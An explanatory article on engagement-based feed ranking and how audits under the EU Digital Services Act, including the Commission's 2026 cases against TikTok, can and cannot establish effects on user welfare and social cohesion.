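# Engagement metrics as proxies for user welfare and social cohesion in audits of platform ranking

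## How feeds are ranked and what a ranking audit examines

A social media feed is an ordered list of posts and videos that software, called a recommender system, assembles for each user. The part of the system that scores the candidate items and puts them in order is the ranker. On most large platforms, the ranker orders items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning users' recorded actions on items, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Regulators and auditors usually want to know whether a ranking leaves people better off (user welfare) and whether it damages social cohesion, meaning the quality of relations within a society, including trust, regard for other groups and restraint from violence. A platform's logs contain neither, so an auditor has to work out how much the recorded actions reveal about welfare and cohesion, and what to measure where they reveal too little.

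### One post through a ranker

Suppose somebody writes an angry post about the cyclists in their town, and a neighbour who does not follow the author opens the app an hour later. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages that determine whether the neighbour sees the post. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. Second, a rough search that takes little computation picks candidates from what can be billions of items. Third, the ranker scores each candidate. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary aims such as variety.

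X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed, which makes these stages unusually easy to inspect. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a post through the 2025 release. For each request, the system gathers about 1,700 candidates. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and others come from about 35 further sources that retrieve posts close to the viewer's interests and past interactions. Filters remove posts that are older than 48 hours or that the viewer has already seen.

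A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of several actions on a post. The model that Bekavac and Mayer examined predicts 15 actions. The version that X published in August 2026 predicts about 60, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the newer code. The most important inputs are often simple. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, lists how often the viewer has engaged with similar posts and how often other people have engaged with this one.

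Probabilities alone do not make an order, because a post that will probably draw a like has to compete with one that might draw a reply. The platform settles the matter with a value model, a formula that turns the predictions into a single score. The usual form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform attaches to it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgements of what each action is worth. Anyone with the logs can check the forecasts against what users went on to do. Some platforms use a neural network instead of the explicit sum, but Moehring and colleagues explain that its training data still contain values the platform has assigned to each kind of behaviour.

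A small example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that judgement. In it, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10, and a tap on "not interested" −20. The angry post competes with a photograph of a repaired footbridge, posted by an account the viewer follows.

| | Footbridge photograph | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.05 |
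| Probability of "not interested" | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Score | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.26 | 0.06 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.36 |

The viewer is more than three times as likely to like the photograph and five times as likely to dismiss the angry post. The angry post still ranks higher because its predicted replies alone add 0.50 to its score. The formula has no term for anger or for whether a reply would be thanks or abuse. If the platform halves the reply weight to 5 and the predictions about the viewer stay the same, the photograph scores 0.21 and the angry post 0.11, so the photograph ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 7.5.

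Adjustments made after the sum can matter as much. X's code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, which would lower the angry complaint about cyclists to 0.27, still just ahead. The August 2026 code also multiplies the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625. If the complaint's author already had a post in this feed, the complaint's score would drop further, to about 0.17, and it would fall behind.

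In 2023, X's actual weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0, according to Li and Gao, and gave a user's report of a post a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies these weights by the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action. It does not count likes or reports already received, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some people had claimed. A one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like would raise it.

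Changing a weight does not always alter a real feed as much as it does in the invented example. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election and then swapped in the August 2026 values. The new order of posts had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. This was a simulation on one corpus. Still, an auditor who finds in the code that a platform has more than halved a weight cannot tell from that alone whether anyone's feed has changed.

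### Why platforms rank by engagement

Platforms receive engagement data immediately and in large quantities. Nearly everything a person does in the app, including scrolling past a post, gives the ranker another example to learn from, whereas survey questions interrupt people and most ignore them. Predicting clicks is also a well-defined technical problem with a record of success, while judging whether a post is good is open-ended. Cunningham adds that platforms worry about appearing to take sides when they judge quality.

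Advertising also gives platforms a financial reason to seek engagement. Moehring and colleagues explain that people who spend more time in an ad-funded app see more advertisements, and their activity yields data that make the advertisements easier to target. Companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. According to Cunningham, however, company leaders care more about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over the long run, and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. Teams pursue engagement because it is easier to measure and because, in experiments, feeds ranked by engagement retain more users than chronological ones.

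Besides engagement, Cunningham counts hundreds of adjustments in a typical ranking function, many of which demote spam, misleading headlines or copied material. Some rankers also include a prediction of how a user would answer a survey question about the item. Engagement is still the largest part of the score on most platforms, and an auditor has to find out how large that part is on the platform being audited.

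A proxy is a quantity that somebody measures in place of the one that matters. Companies use engagement as a proxy for retention and revenue. People who defend the feed as good for its users also treat engagement as a proxy for welfare, reasoning that people engage with what they want and are better off for getting it. One gap in this reasoning is that people comment on posts they dislike as well as posts they like, as Moehring and colleagues note, so a comment alone is ambiguous. Another is that a click measures immediate appeal, and Cunningham objects that readers click before they can know whether the article behind the headline is true. YouTube had a similar problem and in 2012 switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time; clicks fell at first, and retention later rose. Engagement is an even weaker proxy for social cohesion, because cohesion is a relation between people, some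 of whom never touch the post. The cyclists in the example have a stake in how their neighbours regard them, but no action of theirs enters the score. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy also tends to lose its link to the goal once somebody optimises it, and the ranker's whole task is to optimise engagement.

### Three activities called audits

People use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of work on rankers, and the findings are not interchangeable.

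In a compliance audit, an auditor with inside access checks a platform against a rule or against its own statements. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to commission such audits. An inside auditor can interview engineers, read the weights in use, and ask which metrics the company uses to judge its product teams. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish those team metrics along with the weights. Inside access is the best way to establish what a ranker is built to do, but a poor way to learn what it does to people unless the company has measured that. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote the legally required risk assessment even if nobody surveyed its users. Bekavac and Mayer relay a warning from the researchers Meßmer and Degeling that, without concrete methods, such exercises risk becoming "audit-washing".

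Outside auditors work without the platform's cooperation. Some run test accounts, often called sock puppets, that follow a script, such as watching some videos to the end and skipping others, while software records what the feed offers next. Others collect data from real users, who install a browser extension or donate a copy of their history. Test accounts allow tight control, but they don't behave like any particular real user and have no welfare to measure. People who donate data may differ from those who don't. Both methods let researchers see what the ranker shows, but according to Bekavac and Mayer, researchers can use them only to establish that a system behaves in a certain way, not to explain why.

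Reading published code falls between auditing from the inside and auditing from the outside. It is rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that audit concerned news apps. When they read X's 2025 code, roughly 615,000 lines, they could not follow it past 13 points where the running system depends on something X had not released. The missing items included the production values of 30 ranking weights, which were all set to 0.0 in the public files. Readers could therefore see which actions X predicted but not which it rewarded. X's August 2026 release includes weights, but outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code that runs.

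The third activity is the randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign real users to two or more versions of the ranking and compare what happens to each group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the ranking. Platforms constantly run such experiments for their own purposes. Experiments also reveal effects that nobody would predict from the ranking formula. Cunningham describes two experiments run on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, in which some users got a chronological feed for three months. Political posts' share of what these users saw rose by 15 per cent on Facebook and 5 per cent on Instagram, though one might expect it to fall without engagement ranking.

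In the town example, an auditor with inside access could see that the reply weight is 10. Someone using test accounts or donated feeds could find that the angry post repeatedly ranks above the footbridge post. But to learn whether the ranking makes people think worse of cyclists, a researcher would have to give some users a reply weight of 10 and others a weight of 5, wait, and then ask both groups what they think of cyclists.

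### Seconds against years

The central difficulty is deciding how long to wait before measuring outcomes. A ranker gets its feedback within seconds. On X, a refresh within three minutes of the last can reuse the same pool of scored posts; after that, the system fetches and scores candidates again. Welfare and cohesion change over months or years, if at all, and over that time a person's health, job and friendships, or a national election, will usually matter more than the order of posts in an app. The ranker's effect is therefore a small difference that takes many people and a long time to detect.

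Even simple usage figures can take longer to settle than a product team is willing to wait. In a 2018 Facebook experiment with a mostly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and, Cunningham notes, still seemed to be falling when the company's analyst wrote up the result. Moehring and colleagues therefore ask platforms to keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users exempt from product changes, for 12 months or longer.

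The Knight First Amendment Institute observed in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, its commentary on the 2023 release, that platforms tend to adjust their weights often. X has continued to do so. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the public code, Peter Mick lists five successive values for the weight on "not interested" between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. If a twelve-month study of welfare had begun with the August release, the weight would have changed four times before the study was a third of the way through.

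## Deciding what the audit must show

An auditor first has to decide what kind of claim the audit must support, because that affects how long the audit will take. An auditor can report which actions a ranker rewards before its weights change again. Finding out whether the feed makes people lonelier takes longer, and can mean following them for a year. In the European Union, the law partly determines what kind of claim is needed.

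### Four kinds of claim

A design claim is about what the ranker optimises, for example that it gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. An exposure claim is about what the ranker shows and to whom. An experience claim is about what users say about the feed, for example that they regretted the last half hour or would rather not have seen a third of the posts. An outcome claim is about how the ranker changes people or their relations, for example that it increases depression or makes a town's drivers think less of its cyclists.

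| Claim | Evidence | Access | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Weights, training targets, internal documents, interviews with engineers | The company's cooperation, legal powers, or published code | Days to weeks |
| Exposure | Records of what accounts or users saw, ideally beside what another ranking would have shown them | None for test accounts; volunteers for donated data; platform logs for all users | Hours to months |
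| Experience | Users' survey answers, tied to what they saw | A sample of users, in the app or outside it | Days to months |
| Outcome | The same outcome measured in comparable groups under different rankings | Control over the ranking, and people who stay in the study | Months to years |

Exposure claims have a weak and a strong version. Suppose that 30 of the first 100 posts in a resident's feed attack cyclists. An auditor can establish this weak claim by counting. The strong claim, that the ranker put 20 of those posts there, also requires knowing that a chronological feed on the same day would have had only 10 in its first 100. Readers usually take "the algorithm pushes" in the strong sense, so an auditor who has only counted should avoid the phrase.

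None of these claims follows from another. In Li and Gao's simulation of X, a large cut in the reply weight left the order of posts almost unchanged, so an auditor may learn little about exposure from a design finding. Some people enjoy a feed full of quarrels, and others like their feed but sleep less because of it. A user survey is a particularly poor substitute for an outcome measure of social cohesion, because a driver may be content with a feed that has made him dislike cyclists.

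It helps to write the claim as one sentence that names the comparison, the people, the quantity and the period, because a claim like "the feed harms social cohesion" doesn't specify what to measure. For the town experiment, the claim might be that a reply weight of 10, compared with a reply weight of 5, lowers residents' average rating of cyclists by at least two points out of 100 after six months. This claim could turn out to be false, and it commits the auditor to a scale, a smallest effect that counts and a length of study.

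### How an exposure finding turns into an outcome claim

In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, written for Amnesty International, Dittmer (2026) describes the organization's research on TikTok's "For You" feed, the stream of recommended videos that users see when they open the app. In some cases, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This serious finding about exposure comes from test accounts and establishes what the feed can show to an account that behaves in a certain way.

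Dittmer then writes that young people and bereaved parents told Amnesty how the feed had "normalized and exacerbated" teenagers' depression and self-harm. The claim that the feed exacerbated these problems is about outcomes, and testing it requires comparing how these teenagers fared with how they would have fared under a different feed. Test accounts cannot provide that comparison because they have no welfare to measure. Causation could also run the other way. Teenagers who are already low may watch more sad videos, and the ranker would then serve them more, so depressed teenagers would have sadder feeds even if the feeds had no effect on them.

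The testimony from real people gives an auditor good reason to look further, but a parent cannot observe what would have happened without the feed. Dittmer was writing as a campaigner. An auditor with the same material could report that the feed can deliver such a stream within an hour, and that some users and parents believe it made an illness worse. Neither piece of evidence would support combining these into a finding that the feed worsens depression.

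TikTok itself may have had something close to the right comparison. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal company review. TikTok had kept a control group of about 10 per cent of its users without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022. Comparing well-being between the control group and everyone else could show the effect of the changes, which one death cannot, provided that TikTok had assigned users at random and measured well-being in both groups.

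### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces their duties. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's running summary, records that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined the list in August 2026. If the Commission confirms its preliminary findings against a company, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, though the company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments.

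Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires the platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from their design, functioning or use. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The listed risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse" and elections, and "serious negative consequences" for a person's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems influence each risk. Article 35 requires mitigation measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

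Article 34 covers "foreseeable" risks, so a platform has to assess a plausible risk before anybody has measured harm, and a regulator can establish a breach without proving an outcome claim. Article 35 is more demanding because it requires "effective" measures, and somebody has to show that a measure changed something. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, proposes a test for "rabbit holes", the ever narrower streams of similar videos that a feed can lead into. The test is whether the measures reduce how often, and for how long, users receive recommendations that are harmful because they repeat. Isola calls this a question of outcomes, but in the terms used here it is an exposure test. An auditor can therefore run it in weeks, but a measure could pass without changing anyone's mental health.

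The listed risks do not include social cohesion by name. Civic discourse is the nearest heading, and an auditor who wants to examine trust between groups would have to argue that it belongs there. Griffin (2025), a legal scholar, calls the values the Act protects "vaguely-defined and contestable". Because they are vague, platforms can choose which version of a risk they assess, and auditors can object to that choice.

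Article 37 obliges each platform to hire an independent organisation to audit its compliance once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. It requires the auditor to reach "reasonable assurance", defined as high but not absolute, and to give one of three conclusions on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance either way, the report has to explain why. An auditor who has no evidence on outcomes can therefore report that it cannot reach a conclusion.

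Before the audit begins, the platform hands over its own indicators, past measurements and benchmarks, and the auditor derives the compliance criteria from them. An auditor who finds a benchmark inadequate can say so and still reach a conclusion of "positive with comments". A platform that has always counted deleted videos and never asked users about their well-being can therefore steer its audit towards deleted videos without concealing anything.

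The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and testing environments. For Article 34, the auditor examines whether the platform drew on scientific evidence and tested its assumptions with the groups most at risk. For Article 35, the auditor compares how the platform dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a measure. This comparison is weak evidence that the measure affected people, because anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the school calendar or the news, could account for the difference. Auditors must run tests of some kind where they have reasonable doubts, and the regulation's definition of a "test" includes experiments, but it does not require an experiment on users' welfare. Before they start, auditors must describe their criteria, their methods and the size of error they will tolerate, and they must disclose any later changes, which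 makes it harder to decide what a finding means after seeing it.

### What the published reports contain

Most platforms published their second round of audit reports in late November and early December 2025, according to the professional journal Compact (2026). The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found none from the shopping site Temu or the pornography site XNXX by the end of that period. The next round was coming out as 2026 ended. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the new risk assessments and audits on 1 December, when some were still missing. These documents measure companies against the risks listed in the Act, and the two journalists caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

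The reports' descriptions of recommenders are hard to compare between companies. Moehring and colleagues observe that in the first round, platforms differed widely in how they interpreted the Act's definitions of a recommender system. Article 27 obliges platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders, and the researchers want the Commission to interpret this as the specific input data and weights. They would also treat the absence of any metric for long-term value to users as a cause for concern in a risk assessment. A platform could then not cite its lack of a welfare measure as a reason for finding no risk.

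In its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola examines, TikTok describes a problem well but then measures something else. TikTok writes that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. But it rates only a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use and social comparison. It rates this category medium-high in severity and likely to occur, with medium risk remaining after mitigation. The ratings apply to the whole category, so a reader cannot tell how much of the risk TikTok attributes to its ranker.

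TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid showing many similar videos in a row. The company says it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information" but does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support the medium rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion works on videos that break no policy, so the number of removals is not evidence of whether somebody gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people have adopted its user controls, but not what happens to their feeds afterwards. Adoption is itself a recorded action on the platform, so using it as evidence of safety is another case of inferring welfare from engagement.

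TikTok also attributes risks to adults' well-being to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". In their study of the second round of assessments, the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD examine whether a company attributes a risk to its own structure or to other people's misuse, and whether an outsider could assess and measure how well the mitigation works. The distinction also matters for civic discourse. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* reports that platforms described covert campaigns, especially around national elections, and attacks on women and minority groups. These are things people do on a platform, and counting them does not show what the ranking adds. X also named self-censorship by users who had suffered abuse. Engagement data are especially bad at capturing this outcome because they contain no record of posts that users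 were afraid to write.

Newer reports have some of the same weaknesses. In its 2026 assessment, TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Scott and Jahangir found it unclear whether this was all the synthetic video on the platform or only some of it, so the figure measures TikTok's labelling effort and not how much synthetic video users saw.

Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning as well as its paperwork. Pornhub argued in its 2026 assessment that checking ages across the whole site would drive people to less safe alternatives and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had given the same rating a year earlier, and Pornhub had again declined to make the change. The dispute did not concern ranking, but it shows that an auditor can reject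 a platform's account of what is safe, and that a negative conclusion may not persuade the platform.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission brought two cases in 2026 that bear directly on TikTok's recommender. In the first, on 6 February, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act neither defines nor prohibits addictive design, so the case rests on Articles 34 and 35. The Commission drew on TikTok's reports and internal data, the scientific literature and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

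Another law firm, Matheson, lists signs of compulsive use that TikTok allegedly disregarded, including how often and how long people scroll at night and how often they open the app. These are all engagement measures. A product team might welcome a rise in late-night scrolling, while the Commission treats it as a possible loss of self-control. Deciding which reading is right for a given user requires information from outside the log, such as whether the person wanted to stop. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, which also covered their personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

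The second TikTok case, which the Commission announced on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. Officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. The claims in the finding differ in kind and strength.

Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release at length, reports that the algorithm treats repeated watching or liking as "positive signs of interest", even when the videos are about weight loss or body image, and that it gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. In a value model like the one set out earlier, that would mean a high predicted watch time can outweigh the penalty for a tap on "not interested". The Commission did not publish TikTok's weights, and one official told journalists that the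 testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Tests of behaviour alone would leave the mechanism uncertain, but investigators had also obtained internal documents and data, which makes the claim about TikTok's design more credible than an outsider's inference.

The exposure claims are that interacting more with a theme brings more videos on it, and that TikTok's remedies fail to break the pattern. Martin reports that the Commission considers the dispersion models ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, believing that such videos do damage through repetition. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them.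 This is understandable, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating the work, and the public summary doesn't say how many users end up with these repetitive feeds.

The wording on outcomes is more careful in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, which states that rabbit holes "can have a detrimental impact" on mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Speaking to journalists the same day, an official dropped the "can" and said that a chain of hundreds or thousands of similar videos "has a negative impact on people's mental well-being". The evidence that officials described would support the first statement better than the second. Experts can judge that a stream of videos is likely to be bad for a vulnerable teenager, but officials did not describe a comparison of mental health between users who had been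 through such streams and similar users who had not.

The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess adequately how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, and failed to introduce effective mitigation. Neither allegation depends on measured harm. The Commission accepts that TikTok identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but faults it for not analysing them properly. The main evidence for the first breach is what TikTok did or did not examine, and for the second, that the feed keeps showing users similar videos. If both are confirmed, the Commission can fine TikTok without showing that the feed made any user depressed. That is consistent with a law about foreseeable risk, but it would be a mistake to cite the decision later as proof that the feed causes depression.

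The Commission suggests that TikTok should rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission's exposure findings give it reason to expect that these changes would reduce repetition, but they don't show whether users would also be better off, which only a trial of the altered feed could test.

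TikTok replied that the Commission's findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort its platform's architecture, and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, Associated Press). The reply disputes the Commission's account of the design and, by implication, its finding that the controls do not work. The quoted statement contains no figures. If TikTok has experiments showing that tapping "not interested" reduced similar videos for weeks, it can include them in its written response to the Commission. The findings were still preliminary as of early December 2026.

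Dittmer welcomes the case but objects that the Act relies on platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without clear standards. She wants binding design rules that companies must show they follow. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 moves some way in that direction. It would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Such rules suit auditors because a design claim is enough to check them, but they can be easy to satisfy on paper. If "solely" stays in the text and nothing else is added, a platform might comply by giving one survey question a very small weight. A feed that complies could also still be bad for children.

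### Who can get the data

Outside researchers who want to check any of this depend largely on Article 40. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts, which can help establish what circulates on a platform but usually not what a particular person saw. To get exposure logs and the results of experiments that platforms run on their own users, researchers would have to use Article 40(4), which covers non-public data and is open only to those whom a national regulator has vetted.

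By December 2026 the second route had been open for over a year. Brandstätter (2026) reported in May, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained data, though a Commission official said the process was improving. In mid-September regulators had still not approved any request under Article 40(4), according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, an account of a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

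One team's account, the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), helps to explain why. The team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received an answer on 19 February 2026. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, found that the team had failed five of seven conditions. It said, for instance, that they had not proved that they were researchers or given enough detail about their independence from commercial interests. Two of the team had earlier taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience explains little of the failure.

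Applicants also have to request data without knowing exactly what platforms hold. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. While the rules were being drafted, researchers asked for data on platforms' routine experiments, known as A/B tests, which come closest to ready-made evidence for claims about outcomes. A hired auditor can demand the results if the audit needs them, and the Commission can obtain them in an investigation. A university team has to guess that an experiment exists, then show that its results bear on a systemic risk and are not available elsewhere.

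The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, an expert taskforce on access to platform data concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to studying matters such as children's well-being, and proposed steps towards a more secure framework for access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Researchers have also lost some older sources of data, as X withdrew free access to its research interface in 2023 and Meta shut its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

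In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), who led the writing of the taskforce's report, gives an example of why researchers need data access. To settle litigation in the United States, Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections for UK users. Anyone who opens a teenager's account can check that the limit is on. To learn whether teenagers sleep more because of it, a researcher would need usage records from Meta, sleep records from another source, and a comparable group of teenagers without the limit.

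## Working out when engagement misleads

Engagement and welfare often go together, since most people finish the films they like and abandon the ones they don't. But the posts with the highest predicted engagement are not typical of the pool they come from. An auditor can use theory to work out what would have to be true for a feed to be bad for its users, and therefore what to measure, but cannot determine from theory alone whether a particular feed is bad.

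### Four ways a proxy fails

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of what is now called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant can occur without any mistake or bad faith. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest values of the proxy also selects high values of the noise. One notice about a new bus timetable may get forty replies because people care about buses, and another because it misspells the town's name and readers correct it. A feed of the posts with the most replies will contain more than its share of misspellings. The posts in this feed are still better than average, but by less than their reply counts suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says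 this variant seems the easiest to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores. However, discounting every post by the same fraction leaves the order unchanged. Discounting improves the feed only if some kinds of post have noisier reply counts than others and the ranker knows which.

In the extremal variant, optimisation moves the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a platform surveys people who watch between ten and forty minutes a day and finds that those who watch longer are more satisfied. It then ranks by watch time, and some users reach four hours a day, where each further video cuts into their sleep. The survey could not have revealed this harm because it covered no one who watched that much. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A correlation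 from ordinary feeds is therefore poor evidence about the heaviest users, who are often the people auditors worry about most.

The causal variant arises when someone raises the proxy directly, bypassing whatever connected it to the goal. For example, having close friends on a platform may lead people both to comment more and to enjoy it more. If the platform starts prompting everybody to comment, it gets more comments but creates no friendships. Autoplay is a cruder case, since it adds watch time by starting videos that nobody chose. An auditor will find a real correlation in the old data, and has to compare feeds with and without the change to discover that it no longer holds.

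In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals respond to the proxy, as creators do on platforms. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who divide their effort between quality, which users like, and tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging post that the user would not refuse outright. In the model, higher-quality posts tend to contain more tricks, because a post full of tricks needs some quality to keep its readers. The researchers found the same positive correlation in Twitter data.

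Competition for the top place can use up so much of what users would have gained that they end up worse off than with randomly chosen posts. In the model, cracking down on clickbait can even lower the average quality of what people consume. When tricks are harder to use, creators use fewer of them and need less quality to compensate.

### A feed selected on value plus compulsion

A small calculation shows when a weak proxy becomes a harmful one. Let v be a post's value to the user, scaled so that the average post has a value of 0 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 1. Let c be the post's compulsive pull, meaning whatever keeps the user watching regardless of value, also with an average of 0. Engagement is the sum of the two:

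e = v + c

Assume that v and c follow bell-shaped normal distributions. The ranker observes only e and fills the feed with the 1 per cent of posts that score highest on it. The average value of those posts is

average v = 2.665 × Cov(v, e) / SD(e)

The covariance, Cov(v, e), measures how far value and engagement move together. The number 2.665 is how many standard deviations the top 1 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the mean, on average. If s is the SD of c, and r is the correlation between c and v, then

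Cov(v, e) = 1 + rs

SD(e) = √(1 + s² + 2rs)

| Selection of posts | SD of c | Correlation of c with v | Average v in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by value | – | – | 2.67 |
| Top 1% by engagement | 1 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Top 1% by engagement | 3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Random | – | – | 0 |
| Top 1% by engagement | 3 | −0.5 | −0.50 |

If pull varies as much as value and is uncorrelated with it, ranking by engagement achieves about 70 per cent of what ranking by value would. If pull varies three times as much, the figure drops to about 32 per cent, but users still do better than with a random feed. They do worse than random only when the covariance between engagement and value is negative, which requires rs to be below −1. At a correlation of −0.5, that happens once pull varies more than twice as much as value. So an auditor can't establish that engagement ranking is harmful just by showing that compulsive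 posts tend to be less valuable. If pull varies no more than value does, users won't do worse than random even when the correlation is strongly negative.

Stricter selection magnifies the proxy's existing effect. With an SD of 3 and a correlation of −0.5, a feed of the top 10 per cent would average −0.33 instead of −0.50. Stricter selection can't turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one if the distributions are normal, but it can with some other distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between proxy and goal. Here, a long tail would mean that posts with enormous pull are much more common than in a normal distribution, so they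 take the top places almost regardless of their value.

An auditor can use the formula without observing c. They can have users rate the value of a sample of posts, look up the engagement for the same posts and fit a line that predicts value from engagement. The slope of that line is Cov(v, e) / SD(e)², so the average value in the feed is 2.665 times the slope times SD(e). Random noise in the ratings makes the slope less precise but does not bias it. The auditor should compare posts rated by the same person, because heavy and light users differ in too many other ways. The sample should also include posts that the ranker would normally bury, or the auditor will have to assume that the line stays straight beyond the posts people usually see.

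The ratings are the weak point. If someone rates a video highly partly because they have just spent an hour on it, the measure of v also reflects some of c, and engagement will look like a better proxy than it is.

### Users who go on after they want to stop

The selection example takes compulsive pull as given. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models where it might come from. The paper deliberately assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy, and that can see how long they stay but not how much they gain.

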